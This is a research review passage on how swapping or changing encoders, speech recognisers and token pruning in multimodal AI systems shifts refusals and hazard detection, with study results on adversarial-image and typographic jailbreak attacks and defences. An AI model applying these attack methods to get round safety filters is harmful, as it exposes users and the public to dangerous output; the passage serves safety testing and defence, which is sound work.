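The closest thing to a before-and-after test of an encoder swap comes from research on adversarial images, in which an attacker alters the pixels to control the model's answer. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained a more robust version of CLIP, called FARE, and installed it in LLaVA-1.5 without retraining the projector or the language model.

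To make the swap possible, they trained the new encoder to keep its vectors close to the old encoder's. For each picture x, training minimises

L(x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ_old(x)‖²

Here φ_old is the old encoder, φ is the new one, and z ranges over all slightly altered versions of the clean picture x. Even for the worst alteration an attacker could find, the new encoder should produce nearly the same vectors as the old encoder did for the clean picture, so that the language model receives familiar input. An earlier method, TeCoA, instead trains the encoder to classify altered pictures correctly and does not require its vectors to stay close to the old ones.

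The researchers sent 40 harmful requests with each encoder. The attack columns give the number of harmful answers when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 16 or 64 steps out of 255. The last two columns are for ordinary pictures.

| Encoder | Harmful answers, no attack | Attack, 16 steps | Attack, 64 steps | Caption quality | Questions about text in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
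| Original CLIP | 12 | 24 | 36 | 115.5 | 37.1% |
| FARE | 13 | 15 | 23 | 102.4 | 27.6% |
| TeCoA | 14 | 14 | 23 | 88.3 | 20.7% |

Without an attack, the number of harmful answers hardly changed, even though TeCoA cut the system's accuracy on text in pictures by almost half. A large drop in capability can therefore leave the refusal rate nearly unchanged. With only 40 requests, though, the test could easily miss a moderate change, since 12 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 18% to 45%. The mix of topics the system answered may also have shifted. With either new encoder, it answered 8 of 13 requests for disinformation, up from 5, and slightly fewer requests of other kinds.

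The new encoders made the system much safer under attack. Schlarmann and colleagues caution that their test may overestimate this benefit because attacks keep improving.

In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) later compared such swaps with retraining, using HADES, which puts harmful content into the picture. Attack success was 62.4% with the original CLIP encoder and about 56% when they swapped in either of two robust encoders, FARE and Sim-CLIP. It fell to between 45% and 48% when they built the system around much larger robust encoders and trained the projector and language model to match. Because this training also changed the language model, the further drop can't be attributed to perception alone.

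Poorer reading might explain part of the drop in attack success, since accuracy on questions about text in pictures fell from 44.1% with CLIP to 33.4% with FARE and 24.9% with Sim-CLIP. It is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because accuracy was much lower with Sim-CLIP than with FARE but attack success was almost the same. Neither study counted refusals of harmless requests, so a stricter refusal threshold is another possible explanation.

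These measurements also show why developers should test a replacement encoder inside the complete system. *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes Sim-CLIP as a plug-in replacement that keeps accuracy on ordinary pictures. But in Malik and colleagues' tests, Sim-CLIP lowered LLaVA's caption score from 126.5 to 106.8.

Adding an encoder can undo a safety gain while improving ordinary scores. When Malik and colleagues combined a robust encoder with the original CLIP, the caption score on unaltered pictures rose from 110.4 to 125.9. On pictures that an attacker had altered by up to 4 steps, the score fell from 93.2 to 18.1, because an attacker could still exploit the weaker encoder with the robust one in place. A team that tested only unaltered pictures would have approved the change. The experiment measured caption quality,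 not refusals.

None of these experiments covers an ordinary upgrade, in which a developer installs a newer encoder because it performs better. No published study seems to have counted a system's refusals before and after such an upgrade. Results from the robust encoders are weak evidence about ordinary upgrades, because their developers accepted worse ordinary performance in return for resistance to attack, and FARE was trained to keep its vectors close to the old ones. A new encoder from a different family would probably change the vectors far more.

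### Why a capability benchmark cannot replace a safety test

Capability benchmarks consist almost entirely of harmless questions, so a model loses no points by refusing less. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and one in 1,000 benchmark questions. An update then loosens its refusal threshold by 0.5, a smaller shift than a blank image caused in some models, and leaves its sensitivity unchanged. Refusals of harmful requests fall to 63%, but the expected number of refusals on a 1,000-question benchmark only falls from 1 to about 0.2, a change too small to notice.

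Better perception can help an attacker. Wang and colleagues point out that an attack through a picture succeeds only if the model recognises the request in it. Pruning LLaVA-1.5 with TRIM raised its score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, from 64.6 to 66.9. It also raised attack success on FigStep, which uses pictures of written harmful instructions, from 51.6% to 62.2%, a change that MMBench doesn't measure.

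A drop in capability also does not show whether safety has improved or worsened. Both FastV and the method of Gu and colleagues made Qwen-2.5-VL worse at reading text in images. Its OCRBench score fell from 861 to 799 with FastV and to 753 with Gu and colleagues' method. On SafeBench, FastV eliminated refusals, while Gu and colleagues' method raised the refusal rate from 19.0% to 31.5%.

Safety scores are also hard to interpret without capability scores, because an update can lower attack success simply by making the model worse at understanding images. Gu and colleagues therefore had a language model grade each answer, with a separate grade for replies that missed the harmful meaning, and did not count those replies as refusals.

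## Hazards that perception misses or misreports

In the content route, a multimodal system gives a dangerous answer because perception supplied wrong information or left out the danger. This failure is easiest to trace in systems with a text interface, because anyone can read what the language model received.

### How a wrong transcript passes every check

A caller tells a pharmacy's phone assistant, "I have not stopped taking warfarin", and asks whether ibuprofen is safe. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. The assistant transcribes speech before it answers.

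1. The speech recogniser drops "not" and writes "I have stopped taking warfarin".
2. A safety filter reads the transcript, finds an ordinary question about a painkiller and lets it through.
3. The language model reads the same transcript and answers that ibuprofen is fine for most people.
4. A second filter compares the answer with the transcript and finds nothing wrong.

Everything after the first step is reasonable given the transcript, so a stricter filter would not help. Let a be this recording, b a recording of someone who really has stopped taking warfarin, T the recogniser and F the filter. Then

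T(a) = T(b), so F(T(a)) = F(T(b)).

The filter has to block both callers or neither. To tell them apart, the system needs something other than the transcript, such as the recording itself, a second recogniser that makes different mistakes, or a question to the caller.

Other text interfaces have the same weakness. An OCR program that misses a decimal point turns a dose of 0.5 mg into 5 mg. A captioner might describe a photograph as "a man posing in front of hills" and omit the railway track behind him. If the photographer then asks whether the man should take two steps back, the caption contains nothing that would lead the language model to warn against it.

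*Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors in software that turns medical consultations into notes. The researchers added noise to recordings of 272 simulated consultations, transcribed them with the speech recogniser Whisper and gave the transcripts to a language model with fixed settings to write the notes. Steady background noise, such as traffic, raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of unsafe notes from 13.6% without added noise. In one transcript, "I don't see that larger circular rash" lost its "don't". In another, intense pain lasting two hours became pain lasting two days, which makes the case look less urgent. A language model graded the notes against facts that physicians had checked, so the counts depend partly on its judgement.

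The researchers also required the system to support each safety-critical statement with an exact quotation from the transcript. This reduced unsafe notes in heavy noise, mainly by removing unsupported claims. The requirement cannot correct errors in the transcript itself, because a mistranscribed phrase such as "I see that larger circular rash" would still pass as an exact quotation.

### Invented speech and weakened filters

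Recognisers also output words that nobody said. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) summarises earlier measurements of Whisper, in which about 1% of transcripts contained invented content and roughly 38% of those cases were potentially harmful or misleading. In a separate test, Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech.

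For *HALAS* (2026), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues had people mark invented text in the output of seven recognisers on 3,611 clips from company earnings calls. The researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed, so the rates of invented text are much higher than in ordinary use, but they allow a comparison between recognisers.

| Recogniser | Clips with invented text | Word error rate |
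|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.8% | 74.2% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 23.8% | 31.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 Turbo | 29.4% | 37.3% |
| CrisperWhisper | 21.4% | 41.1% |

Switching from large-v3 to the faster Turbo version would produce more invented text on clips like these. Choosing a model by word error rate would favour large-v3, although CrisperWhisper invented text slightly less often. Many inventions were harmless fillers such as "thank you", but a language model classified more than a quarter of the inventions by large-v3 and CrisperWhisper as severely distorting the meaning.

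Even a few wrong words can weaken a safety filter. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) created 24,000 synthetic spoken dialogues, each with one unsafe turn, and had language models score their safety from 0 to 1. For each severity level, they measured how far the average score fell below that of safe dialogues, then used the smallest drop. For a text-only Llama model, this drop was 0.457 with correct transcripts, 0.282 with transcripts from a large version of Whisper and 0.288 with those from a small version. The large version got 1.95% of words wrong in the unsafe turns and the small one 5.27%, so the more accurate recogniser did not help this filter. The researchers suggest that only a few words reveal the danger, and that average error rates do not show whether the recogniser lost those words.

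The effect depends on the model that reads the transcript. MiniCPM-o 4.5, also working from text alone, scored unsafe dialogues as safer than safe ones when given correct transcripts, but as less safe when given Whisper's. Developers therefore need to test a new recogniser with the filter that will use it. They can also prepare a text filter for recognition errors. In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) converted training text into speech and back so that their filter learned from the kind of mistakes a recogniser makes.

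### Transcribing first or taking audio directly

A transcript leaves out sounds that are not words, such as gunfire, and may not show that the speaker is a child. Kang and colleagues therefore run a sound detector alongside the transcript filter. The combination averaged 87.1% accuracy across seven tests, compared with 74.0% for Gemini 3 judging the audio directly. The gains were much larger on the three tests the researchers built themselves than on the other four.

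Systems that take audio directly can use these sounds but often do not. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) presents 183 telephone scenarios in which the caller's words stay the same while the voice or background changes. In one, a caller agrees to a utility disconnection while a medical monitor beeps in the background, and the regulator's rules require the company to put the disconnection on hold. All four leading systems identified the monitor when asked about the sound, but three scheduled the disconnection and none applied the hold.

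In calls where the sound indicated a need for protective action, a pipeline that first transcribed the audio carried out the routine request 58% of the time, compared with an average of 41% for 28 systems that take audio directly. Those systems use different language models from the pipeline, so transcription is not the only possible cause of the gap. In a more controlled comparison, 23 of the 28 systems received either the audio or an exact transcript of the same call. The unsafe rate was 54% with transcripts and 42% with audio, and audio did not cause more needless protective actions. Most of the voices were synthetic.

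The survey *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models* (2025) reports that models with audio input often accept harmful spoken requests even when they can refuse similar written ones, and that they are considerably less safe than the language models they are built on. Replacing a transcription stage with an audio encoder may therefore produce a system that detects more hazards but refuses fewer harmful requests.

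### Different encoders make different mistakes

With a vector interface, nobody can read what the language model received, so researchers have to infer perception errors from the system's behaviour. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares encoders on about 10,000 examples. Each example has a picture, a true description and a description with one deliberate error, such as a wrong colour or an object that isn't there. The system fails if it assigns a higher probability to the false description than to the true one.

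Systems with the CLIP encoder made fewer errors about which objects were present. Those with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, did better on colours and actions. Those with Vary, an encoder trained to recognise text, had much lower error rates on text in pictures. Replacing CLIP with DINOv2 might help a system tell a red traffic light from a green one but make it more likely to overlook a child on the crossing, and an average score could hide this trade-off. Because the test compares probabilities of prepared descriptions, it does not show how often a system would make these errors in its own answers.

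### Confident answers without the evidence

Many products send low-confidence answers to a person or a stronger model. This safeguard works only if confidence falls when perception has lost something important. In *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning*, Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by asking LLaVA-1.5-7B whether particular objects were present in photographs after a program had discarded most of the visual tokens.

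In 4,557 answers, the object asked about was present in the photograph but had lost all its tokens. Accuracy on these questions was 17%, compared with 59% when the model received every token. Average confidence was 0.82, about the same as the 0.80 with every token. In one case, the program kept only 3% of the area of a bus that filled much of the picture. Nothing in the model's input indicated that tokens were missing, and the model denied with a confidence of 0.96 that there was a bus.

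Putting object tokens back confirmed that their removal had caused the wrong answers. For questions where FastV had removed every token showing the object, the researchers replaced up to eight of the remaining tokens with ones that showed it, and accuracy rose from 5.0% to 64.6%. Swapping in the same number of tokens from elsewhere in the picture did not help.

Confidence stayed useful with pruning methods that spread the kept tokens across the image. With one such method and 128 of the 576 tokens, accuracy was within a percentage point of the full model's, and confidence matched accuracy more closely than before pruning. Tan and colleagues could therefore have the model answer from 64 tokens and retry with all 576 when its confidence was low. This used 36% of the full model's input tokens while keeping the expected share of changed answers below 2%. With FastV, the same scheme used 105%,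 because confidence was a poor guide to which answers had changed.

### Hazards that need both the image and the request

A photograph of a red traffic light and the question "Can I cross now?" are each harmless, but answering yes to the two together could kill someone. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) built pairs of pictures that differ only in one small region, such as the colour of the light or whether a detergent pod is on a child's saucer. They asked three open models whether each combination of picture and request was safe, along with a perception question about the changed region, such as "Is the traffic light red?"

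The models called an unsafe picture safe in 78 cases, and in 61 of those they answered the perception question correctly. Some correct answers could be guesses, since the question has only two answers. However, in 54 of the 78 cases the model answered correctly for both pictures in the pair, which it could not do by always saying yes. The test is weaker because the question names the hazard, and a model that can confirm a red light when asked might still fail to notice it unprompted.

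To find where the hazard was lost, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on the unsafe picture, replaced some of its hidden states at one layer with those from the safe picture, and measured how much of the "safe" verdict returned:

R = (P_patched − P_unsafe) / (P_safe − P_unsafe)

Each P is the probability the model assigns to "safe". If P is 0.9 for the green light and 0.1 for the red light, and patching raises the red-light probability to 0.7, then R is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. A high R means the patched positions at that layer carry the information behind the verdict.

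In the early layers, this information was in the visual tokens, especially those of the changed region. In the middle layers, it was in the text after the image (the user's request and the markers before the answer). From a certain layer onwards, the last input token carried nearly all of it. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, this was layer 44 of 64.

The researchers then examined 59 pairs in which the model answered the perception question about the hazard correctly but judged both pictures safe. The visual tokens of the changed region encoded the hazard as strongly as in pairs that the model judged correctly, but the text after the image picked up only 9% to 20% as much of it. This rose to 75% to 85% when the model answered the perception question about the same pictures. The encoder had supplied the information, but the language model carried little of it forward when the question was about safety.

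Strengthening the text's attention to the most relevant visual tokens recovered 32 of the 59 missed hazards, while the best alternative recovered 18. The change also helped on MSSBench, a separate test of safe and unsafe situations, where InternVL3-8B judged 187 of 600 pairs correctly, up from 72.

More accurate perception alone would therefore address only a minority of these failures, at most the 17 in which the model got the perception question wrong. Mangla's estimate for sound is similar. For the four leading systems, perfect recognition of the cues would raise the score by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for perfect decisions. A new encoder might also change how well the language model takes a perceived hazard into account when it responds, but neither study tested that.

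### Declining to answer despite the evidence

A system may also withhold a warning that it has the visual evidence to give. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, asked three open models ordinary questions about photographs, with and without an instruction to abstain when the answer was uncertain or not visible. On POPE, a set of questions about whether objects are present, Qwen3-VL-8B always answered without the instruction but declined 56% of questions with it. LLaVA-v1.6 declined only 4%. (The paper prints these rates as 0.56% and 0.04%, but with 2,000 questions per test, 0.04% would be less than one question.)

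The researchers tested whether the picture still mattered when a model declined to answer. They compared the score of the first word of its reply when it was given the original picture and when it was given a corrupted one. The picture affected refusals as well as ordinary answers. When the researchers suppressed the internal direction associated with declining, the models answered again. The instruction therefore seems to affect the decision to answer and not perception.

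Some of the withheld answers may still have been wrong. The picture can influence the first word of a refusal without containing a clear answer, and a model that declines a question it would have got wrong has followed the instruction properly. But a missing answer is poor evidence that a system failed to perceive something. If an assistant for blind people stops saying whether the crossing light is red, the cause may be a cautious instruction, a shift in the refusal threshold or an encoder that no longer detects the light.

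### The written-description test

When a request with a picture draws an unsafe answer, a correct written description of the picture can help to identify the cause. A person writes the description, and the tester runs the request once with the description alone and once with both the picture and the description. Different combinations of results point to different causes.

| Description alone | Picture and description | Likely cause |
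|---|---|---|
| Safe answer | Safe answer | The hazard was missing from the perception output, or the language model did not use it |
| Safe answer | Unsafe answer | The visual tokens change the model's behaviour even when it has the facts |
| Unsafe answer | Unsafe answer | The language model misjudges the situation even without a picture |

The first result needs a follow-up question, such as "Is there a railway track in the picture?" A wrong answer suggests the content route, while a correct one suggests that the information arrived but had too little effect, as in the pairs that Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues traced. The second result suggests the form route.

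Existing experiments support parts of this test. In the other set of 57 pairs from Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues, the picture stays the same and one word of the request changes, for example from standing "behind" a cliff railing to standing "beyond" it. Qwen2.5-VL judged 43 pairs correctly with the picture, 42 with a caption in its place and 23 with neither. The caption evidently contained nearly everything the model needed. As described earlier, LLaVA gave far fewer unsafe answers when Liu and colleagues replaced irrelevant pictures with captions, which is consistent with the form route.

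Mangla tried the equivalent for sound by adding a written note about the caller's voice or the background. With the note, gemini-3.7-flash acted correctly on every call with a significant background sound, but on only 66% of calls where the caller's emotional state should have changed the action. On calls where the instructions did not say how to respond to the emotion, adding both the note and an explicit rule raised the share of correct actions from 40% to 83%.

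The model under test should not write the description itself. When gemini-3.7-flash wrote its own description before acting, its results barely improved, and it often understated what was in the audio. For example, it described an abusive tirade as "frustrated" but "civil".

A description can also give away the answer, because mentioning the railway track hints that it matters. The writer should state facts without calling them dangerous and include ordinary details. The tester should also describe a safe version of the scene, with the track well away from the man, at the same length, and check that the model does not also object to it.

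## Making a perception component replaceable

An update to a perception component can change refusals by changing the form of the vectors that reach the language model. A developer can try to prevent this by adapting the projector and leaving the language model unchanged, by making the new vectors resemble the old ones, or by training the language model to behave safely with a wider range of vectors. These methods can't restore information that a new encoder fails to pick up. Most of them come from research on cost or accuracy, so there is little evidence of how they affect refusals.

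### Retraining only the projector

The developer installs the new encoder, freezes it and the language model, and trains a new projector between them. The language model's weights don't change, so its behaviour on requests without images stays the same. Its behaviour on requests with images can still change, because the new projector determines which vectors the language model receives.

Lee and colleagues used this method to connect an encoder to a language model it was not built for. They started from the projector that belonged to the encoder's original language model and translated its output into the new model's input space. To find the translation, they compared the vectors that the two language models use for the same pieces of words and chose the matrix W and offset c that minimised

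Σ ‖W e_old + c − e_new‖²

The fit was poor. For the smaller models tested, the remaining error was 77% to 89% of the target vectors' total squared length, so most of the improvement had to come from training.

Retraining a projector can also repair a particular weakness. Training on 1,000 examples of matching points between pictures raised the score on that task from 26.2% to 56.4%, and slightly raised the combined score on 13 other visual tasks. But the projector did not learn to handle situations missing from its training data. The main system had trained only on single images. When it received several at once, 44.5% of its replies contained no usable answer, compared with 1.7% when it received the same questions without images.

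Lee and colleagues also warn against relying on a projector for safety. If the language model is frozen, anything trained into the projector acts like an instruction in the prompt, and a stronger prompt can override it. They did not test refusals.

Training only the projector takes little compute. In *Projector Is All You Train*, Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026) connected an encoder for 3D objects to three language models. They trained either the projector alone or the projector together with small add-on weights in the language model, and each run lasted 16 hours on one GPU. Projector-only training processed about twice as many examples in that time, and the resulting systems usually classified objects at least as well as those trained with the add-on weights. Freezing the language model may still limit quality in other settings. According to *EmbeddingGemma 2*, a text-only language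 model seems to understand images and sound less well if it is kept frozen, and many of the strongest search models train the language model further.

### Keeping new vectors compatible with old ones

Search engines for images faced a similar problem earlier, because a new encoder makes every stored vector obsolete. *Learning Along the Arrow of Time* (2025) calls an update backward-compatible if the new model's vectors can search a database of the old model's vectors. Shen, Xiong and colleagues proposed a way to achieve this in 2020, in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*. Training minimises

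L = L_new + λ L_compat

L_new measures how well the new encoder does its own task, and L_compat measures how badly the old model's unchanged classifier performs on the new vectors. A larger λ keeps the new vectors closer to the old ones but leaves the encoder less room to improve.

Positive-congruent training, which followed in 2021, preserves the old classifier's correct answers rather than its vectors. It trains a new classifier to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the examples the old one got right. This reduces negative flips, which are examples that the old classifier got right and the new one gets wrong. The method is closer to what a safety team wants, which is for the system to keep refusing harmful requests.

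An experiment on classifiers shows what can happen when nobody enforces compatibility. In *Towards Compatible Fine-tuning for Vision-Language Model Updates*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained add-ons for the encoder CLIP and moved them unchanged to an upgraded version, EVA-CLIP. The table gives average accuracy over 11 image datasets.

| Add-on trained for CLIP | With CLIP | With EVA-CLIP |
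|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 70.8% |
| Linear classifier on the output vectors | 78.2% | 1.8% |
| CLIP-Adapter, which adjusts the output features | 79.6% | 67.3% |
| CoOp, a learned prompt at the text encoder's input | 79.9% | 75.4% |

The upgraded encoder performed better on its own, but the linear classifier no longer worked with it. A harmful-content filter that uses an encoder's output in the same way could fail just as completely. The learned prompt degraded less, probably because the early layers of CLIP's text encoder changed less in the upgrade than the later ones.

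Recent methods try to avoid retraining the encoder. *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026) points out that the older approach cannot make a finished encoder compatible, because its constraint must be applied during training. Its method instead trains a small adapter on top of the finished model. *Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair* (2026) describes two related tools. Drift-Adapter maps new search queries into the old vector space, and Embedding-Converter translates vectors from one model to another.

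Such tools mainly delay re-encoding. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) states in its full title that reusing an old index "defers, never avoids" re-encoding in a complete migration. *RELAY* (2026) still involves re-encoding, but it trains the encoder for search queries first, so that results improve before the company starts to re-encode its stored items. Its final accuracy, the share of searches whose first result was correct, was within 0.97 percentage points of that of a method that trained both encoders together.

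For multimodal assistants, the nearest evidence comes from FARE, a robust encoder that Schlarmann and colleagues trained to imitate CLIP's vectors. Using it hardly changed the number of harmful answers to ordinary pictures. Search accuracy alone would not be a good enough test, because it depends on which vectors lie close together, whereas refusal may depend on a small shift in one particular direction. Strict compatibility also creates a safety risk. If the old encoder gave nearly the same vectors for a shelf with and without a bottle of bleach, a new encoder that copies those vectors will miss the bleach too.

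### Training an encoder against a small stand-in

In *Zero-Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates*, Yue, Singla and colleagues (2025) trained encoders with a small substitute for the language model. They then plugged the encoders into the full model without further training, a step they call grafting.

To build the substitute, the researchers examined how the language model's next-word prediction changes from layer to layer. In Llama-3B, which has 28 layers, predictions began to converge on the final answer at about layer 16. They kept the layers before that point and the last layer, and replaced the eleven in between with a single layer. After training the new layer and a projector, they froze the substitute and trained the encoder and projector to work with it.

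The table shows accuracy on POPE's questions about objects and on SEED-Bench, a broader set of questions about images. Each cell gives the score with the substitute, then with the full Llama-3B.

| Language model used to train the encoder | POPE | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute with the original early layers | 70.4 → 80.1 | 53.2 → 53.1 |
| Substitute with most early layers replaced | 63.2 → 2.7 | 25.8 → 25.3 |
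| Substitute with some early layers retrained | 84.4 → 22.3 | 59.8 → 40.7 |

When the substitute kept the original early layers, grafting worked almost as well as training an encoder with the full Llama-3B from the start, which scored 81.7 and 54.2. Retraining some of those layers gave the best scores with the substitute itself but ruined the transfer. An encoder therefore seems to become fitted to a language model's early layers, so an update that changes them could break the fit even if the encoder stays the same.

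With Llama-70B, training an encoder on a substitute before training the whole system cut the total training cost by about 45%. Some failed grafts were easy to spot because the model replied that it had received no image. Yue and colleagues tested visual understanding but not refusals. A developer could use a substitute to screen candidate encoders cheaply, but would still need to test refusals on the full model, because the substitute lacks most of the later layers, which may affect refusals.

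### Safety training across encoder settings

Developers may have good reasons to take vectors from a different encoder layer. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, found that the best features for reading text, answering questions and estimating depth were in different intermediate layers of the same encoder. They then trained the encoder further so that its output layer produced the features most useful to a language model. This lets developers always use the output layer, but it also changes the vectors that layer produces.

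Bachu and colleagues found that changing the layer can weaken refusals, and they propose safety training on the layers a product might use. Their method, layer-wise PPO, adapts proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

1. Pair a harmful written request with a harmless picture, and take the picture's vectors from the chosen encoder layer.
2. Let the language model answer, and have a reward model trained on human preferences score the answer.
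3. Adjust the language model to raise the score, with a limit on how far each step can move it.

The quantity to maximise is

R = r(x, y) − η D(π, π₀)

Here r is the score for answer y to request x, D measures how far the language model π has moved from its starting version π₀, and η sets the size of the penalty for moving. The penalty makes the model less likely to lose its other abilities. The encoder and projector stay frozen.

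The table shows the share of unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5 before and after this training, as judged by Llama Guard.

| Encoder layers | Ten-request set | minijailbreak-V28K | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 75.4% → 45.2% | 53.8% → 18.4% | 83.3% → 67.9% |
| 9–16 | 70.0% → 47.5% | 49.3% → 9.6% | 53.5% → 37.8% |
| 17–24 | 48.5% → 21.3% | 48.6% → 3.5% | 51.2% → 21.6% |

Human raters also judged fewer answers harmful after training, and average accuracy on questions about photographs fell only from 48.7% to 48.2%. The large gains on minijailbreak-V28K may be partly due to similarity between the training and test requests, which came from the same wider collection.

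Unsafe answers fell sharply even in the group that contains the usual layer, so some of the benefit probably comes from extra safety training in general. Early layers remained the least safe on two of the three sets. With some middle layers, harmful answers were replaced by confused replies, such as "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what you're asking," rather than by clear refusals.

The main drawback is that each run covers only one layer. Bachu and colleagues leave training on all layers at once to future work and caution that it might weaken both safety and usefulness. The same approach could be extended to resolutions and token limits, but each added setting would need its own training examples and tests.

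### Token selection that preserves refusals

Wang and colleagues traced weaker refusals to attention concentrating on harmful parts of a picture. They propose a correction for token pruning, called Safety-Aware Pruning, that needs no training and runs each time the model answers.

First, it looks for visual tokens that receive a lot of attention and differ from a safe reference. Each token v gets the score

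a(v) × [1 − cos(v, s)]

where a(v) is the average attention it receives from the words of the request, and s is a vector computed from an instruction to answer safely. The cosine is 1 when v and s point the same way, so a token that resembles the safe reference scores close to zero. The method marks the ten highest-scoring tokens as suspect.

It then replaces the least important tenth of the kept tokens with randomly chosen tokens that pruning had discarded. Finally, it moves 60% of the suspect tokens' attention to the restored ones. If LLaVA-1.5 keeps 144 tokens and the ten suspect ones hold half the attention, their share falls to 20%, and about 14 restored tokens share the other 30%.

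With the correction, attack success fell from 60–63% to 45–50% across five pruning methods. The unpruned model's rate was 54%, so the correction does more than undo the effect of pruning. Average usefulness rose or fell by at most 1.4 points. With the pruning method TRIM, most of the safety gain came from moving attention, but doing this without restoring tokens lowered the MMBench score from 66.9 to 63.2. Doing both raised it to 67.3.

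The correction adds little time. The unpruned model took 94.3 milliseconds, TRIM took 55.9, and TRIM with the correction took 57.2. A separate safety filter gave similar protection but raised the total to 160.1 milliseconds, longer than the unpruned model took.

The reduction of "up to 62%" in the paper's abstract is a drop of 62 percentage points, from 72.0% to 10.3%, on one benchmark with one pruning method. It comes from an extended version of the paper's method that also shifts attention between the words of the request. The three safety benchmarks contain only harmful requests, so the tests did not measure needless refusals. Moving attention away from dangerous-looking objects might also make an assistant worse at warning about them. A developer would need to test for that separately, and to test models other than LLaVA-1.5. Using the paper's method also requires access to the model's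 internal attention.

### Does joint training remove the problem?

A developer could avoid encoder swaps by training the encoder and language model together from the start. Safety training would then cover the visual tokens that the released system uses, and there would be no mismatch from building the parts separately.

Brown and colleagues give good evidence that joint training can remove the separate stage of encoder training without reducing capability, although their largest language model had only 6.4 billion parameters. They gave every design the same total computation, including any separate training of the encoder. An encoder trained jointly from scratch matched four kinds of pretrained encoder when pretraining took up to 15% of the total. When pretraining took 60%, the pretrained encoders led to worse results on both images and text.

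Removing the encoder itself was harder, because an encoder-free model scored lower in visual question answering than a model with a separate encoder. Adding parameters shared between images and text did not close the gap. When the same number of parameters was instead reserved for visual tokens in the language model's first eight layers, the encoder-free model scored 45.0%, against 44.4% for the model with a separate encoder.

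The study measured question answering, language ability, caption prediction and speed. It does not show whether joint training makes refusals more stable or helps a model notice hazards, or how a later change of resolution or token limit would affect either one. Both settings can still be changed in a jointly trained system. If the developer later retrains the whole system to improve its vision, the language model changes too, so the developer can no longer assume that behaviour on text alone has stayed the same.

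The design with reserved parameters might offer a compromise. Text-only requests never use the vision-only weights, so a developer could retrain only those weights without changing the model's responses to such requests. Brown and colleagues did not test this way of updating a model, and it could still change whether the model refuses requests that include images.

### Refitting the language model to a new encoder

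Developers often train the language model further so that it makes better use of a new encoder. This can damage behaviour unrelated to images.

Iskandar and colleagues measured such damage after training on harmless descriptions of 3D objects. Qwen3.5-9B's score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell from 83.6% to 67.8%, while its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, stayed at about 51%. For the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, IFEval fell from 80.4% to 38.8%, yet the score on the picture questions in MMMU rose from 49.4% to 54.5%. This rise was misleading because the test compared only the probabilities of the listed answers. On open questions, the model sometimes wrote a caption when it should have given a number.

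The training data were narrow, and a broader mixture would probably do less harm. But developers teach refusal in much the same way as instruction-following, so refusal could erode too. Iskandar and colleagues did not test this.

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B on 1,500 examples of faces paired with racist answers, then asked it unrelated questions. A language model scored the worst of three replies to each question from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more harmful replies. The original model averaged 1.4 on questions with images. After training in the main setting, the average was 70.7 with images and 41.2 with text alone.

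In the setting that trained the fewest parameters, the averages were 39.1 with images and 1.2 with text, so a team that tested only text would have concluded that the model was unharmed.

Gulati and Raval's study is indirect evidence about encoder updates, because they deliberately chose harmful data and a developer refitting a model would not. It does show that tests without images can miss serious damage. Further training on harmless examples reduced the harmful behaviour but did not remove it, so developers have reason to keep the old language model available until the refitted one has passed safety tests with images.

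## How carmakers and robotaxi companies test perception updates

Self-driving cars are the closest working precedent for testing perception updates. In many of them, a learned perception system turns camera images and other sensor data into a description of the road, and a planner uses that description to decide how to steer and brake. A bad perception update can cause the car to injure people even though the planner's code has not changed.

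The description that perception passes to the planner is typically a list of objects with their positions, speeds and types. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) distinguishes three ways the list can be wrong. Perception can miss a road user, underestimate a speed, or classify a pedestrian as a cyclist. Engineers can check what the planner received by reading the list, much as they can read a transcript in an assistant with a text interface. This check is harder in cars where a single network turns sensor data directly into steering and braking.

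### The test ladder

Developers have five main ways to test a new perception system, each closer to real traffic than the one before.

1. Component tests. The new detector processes labelled recordings, and engineers count its mistakes.
2. Replay. The new software reprocesses sensor data from earlier drives, and engineers compare its output with the old version's.
3. Closed-loop simulation. The complete driving system controls a simulated car, and the simulated world responds to what the car does.
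4. Supervised road tests. The car drives itself, first on a closed course and then in traffic, with a trained person ready to take over.
5. Staged release. A small group of vehicles gets the update first.

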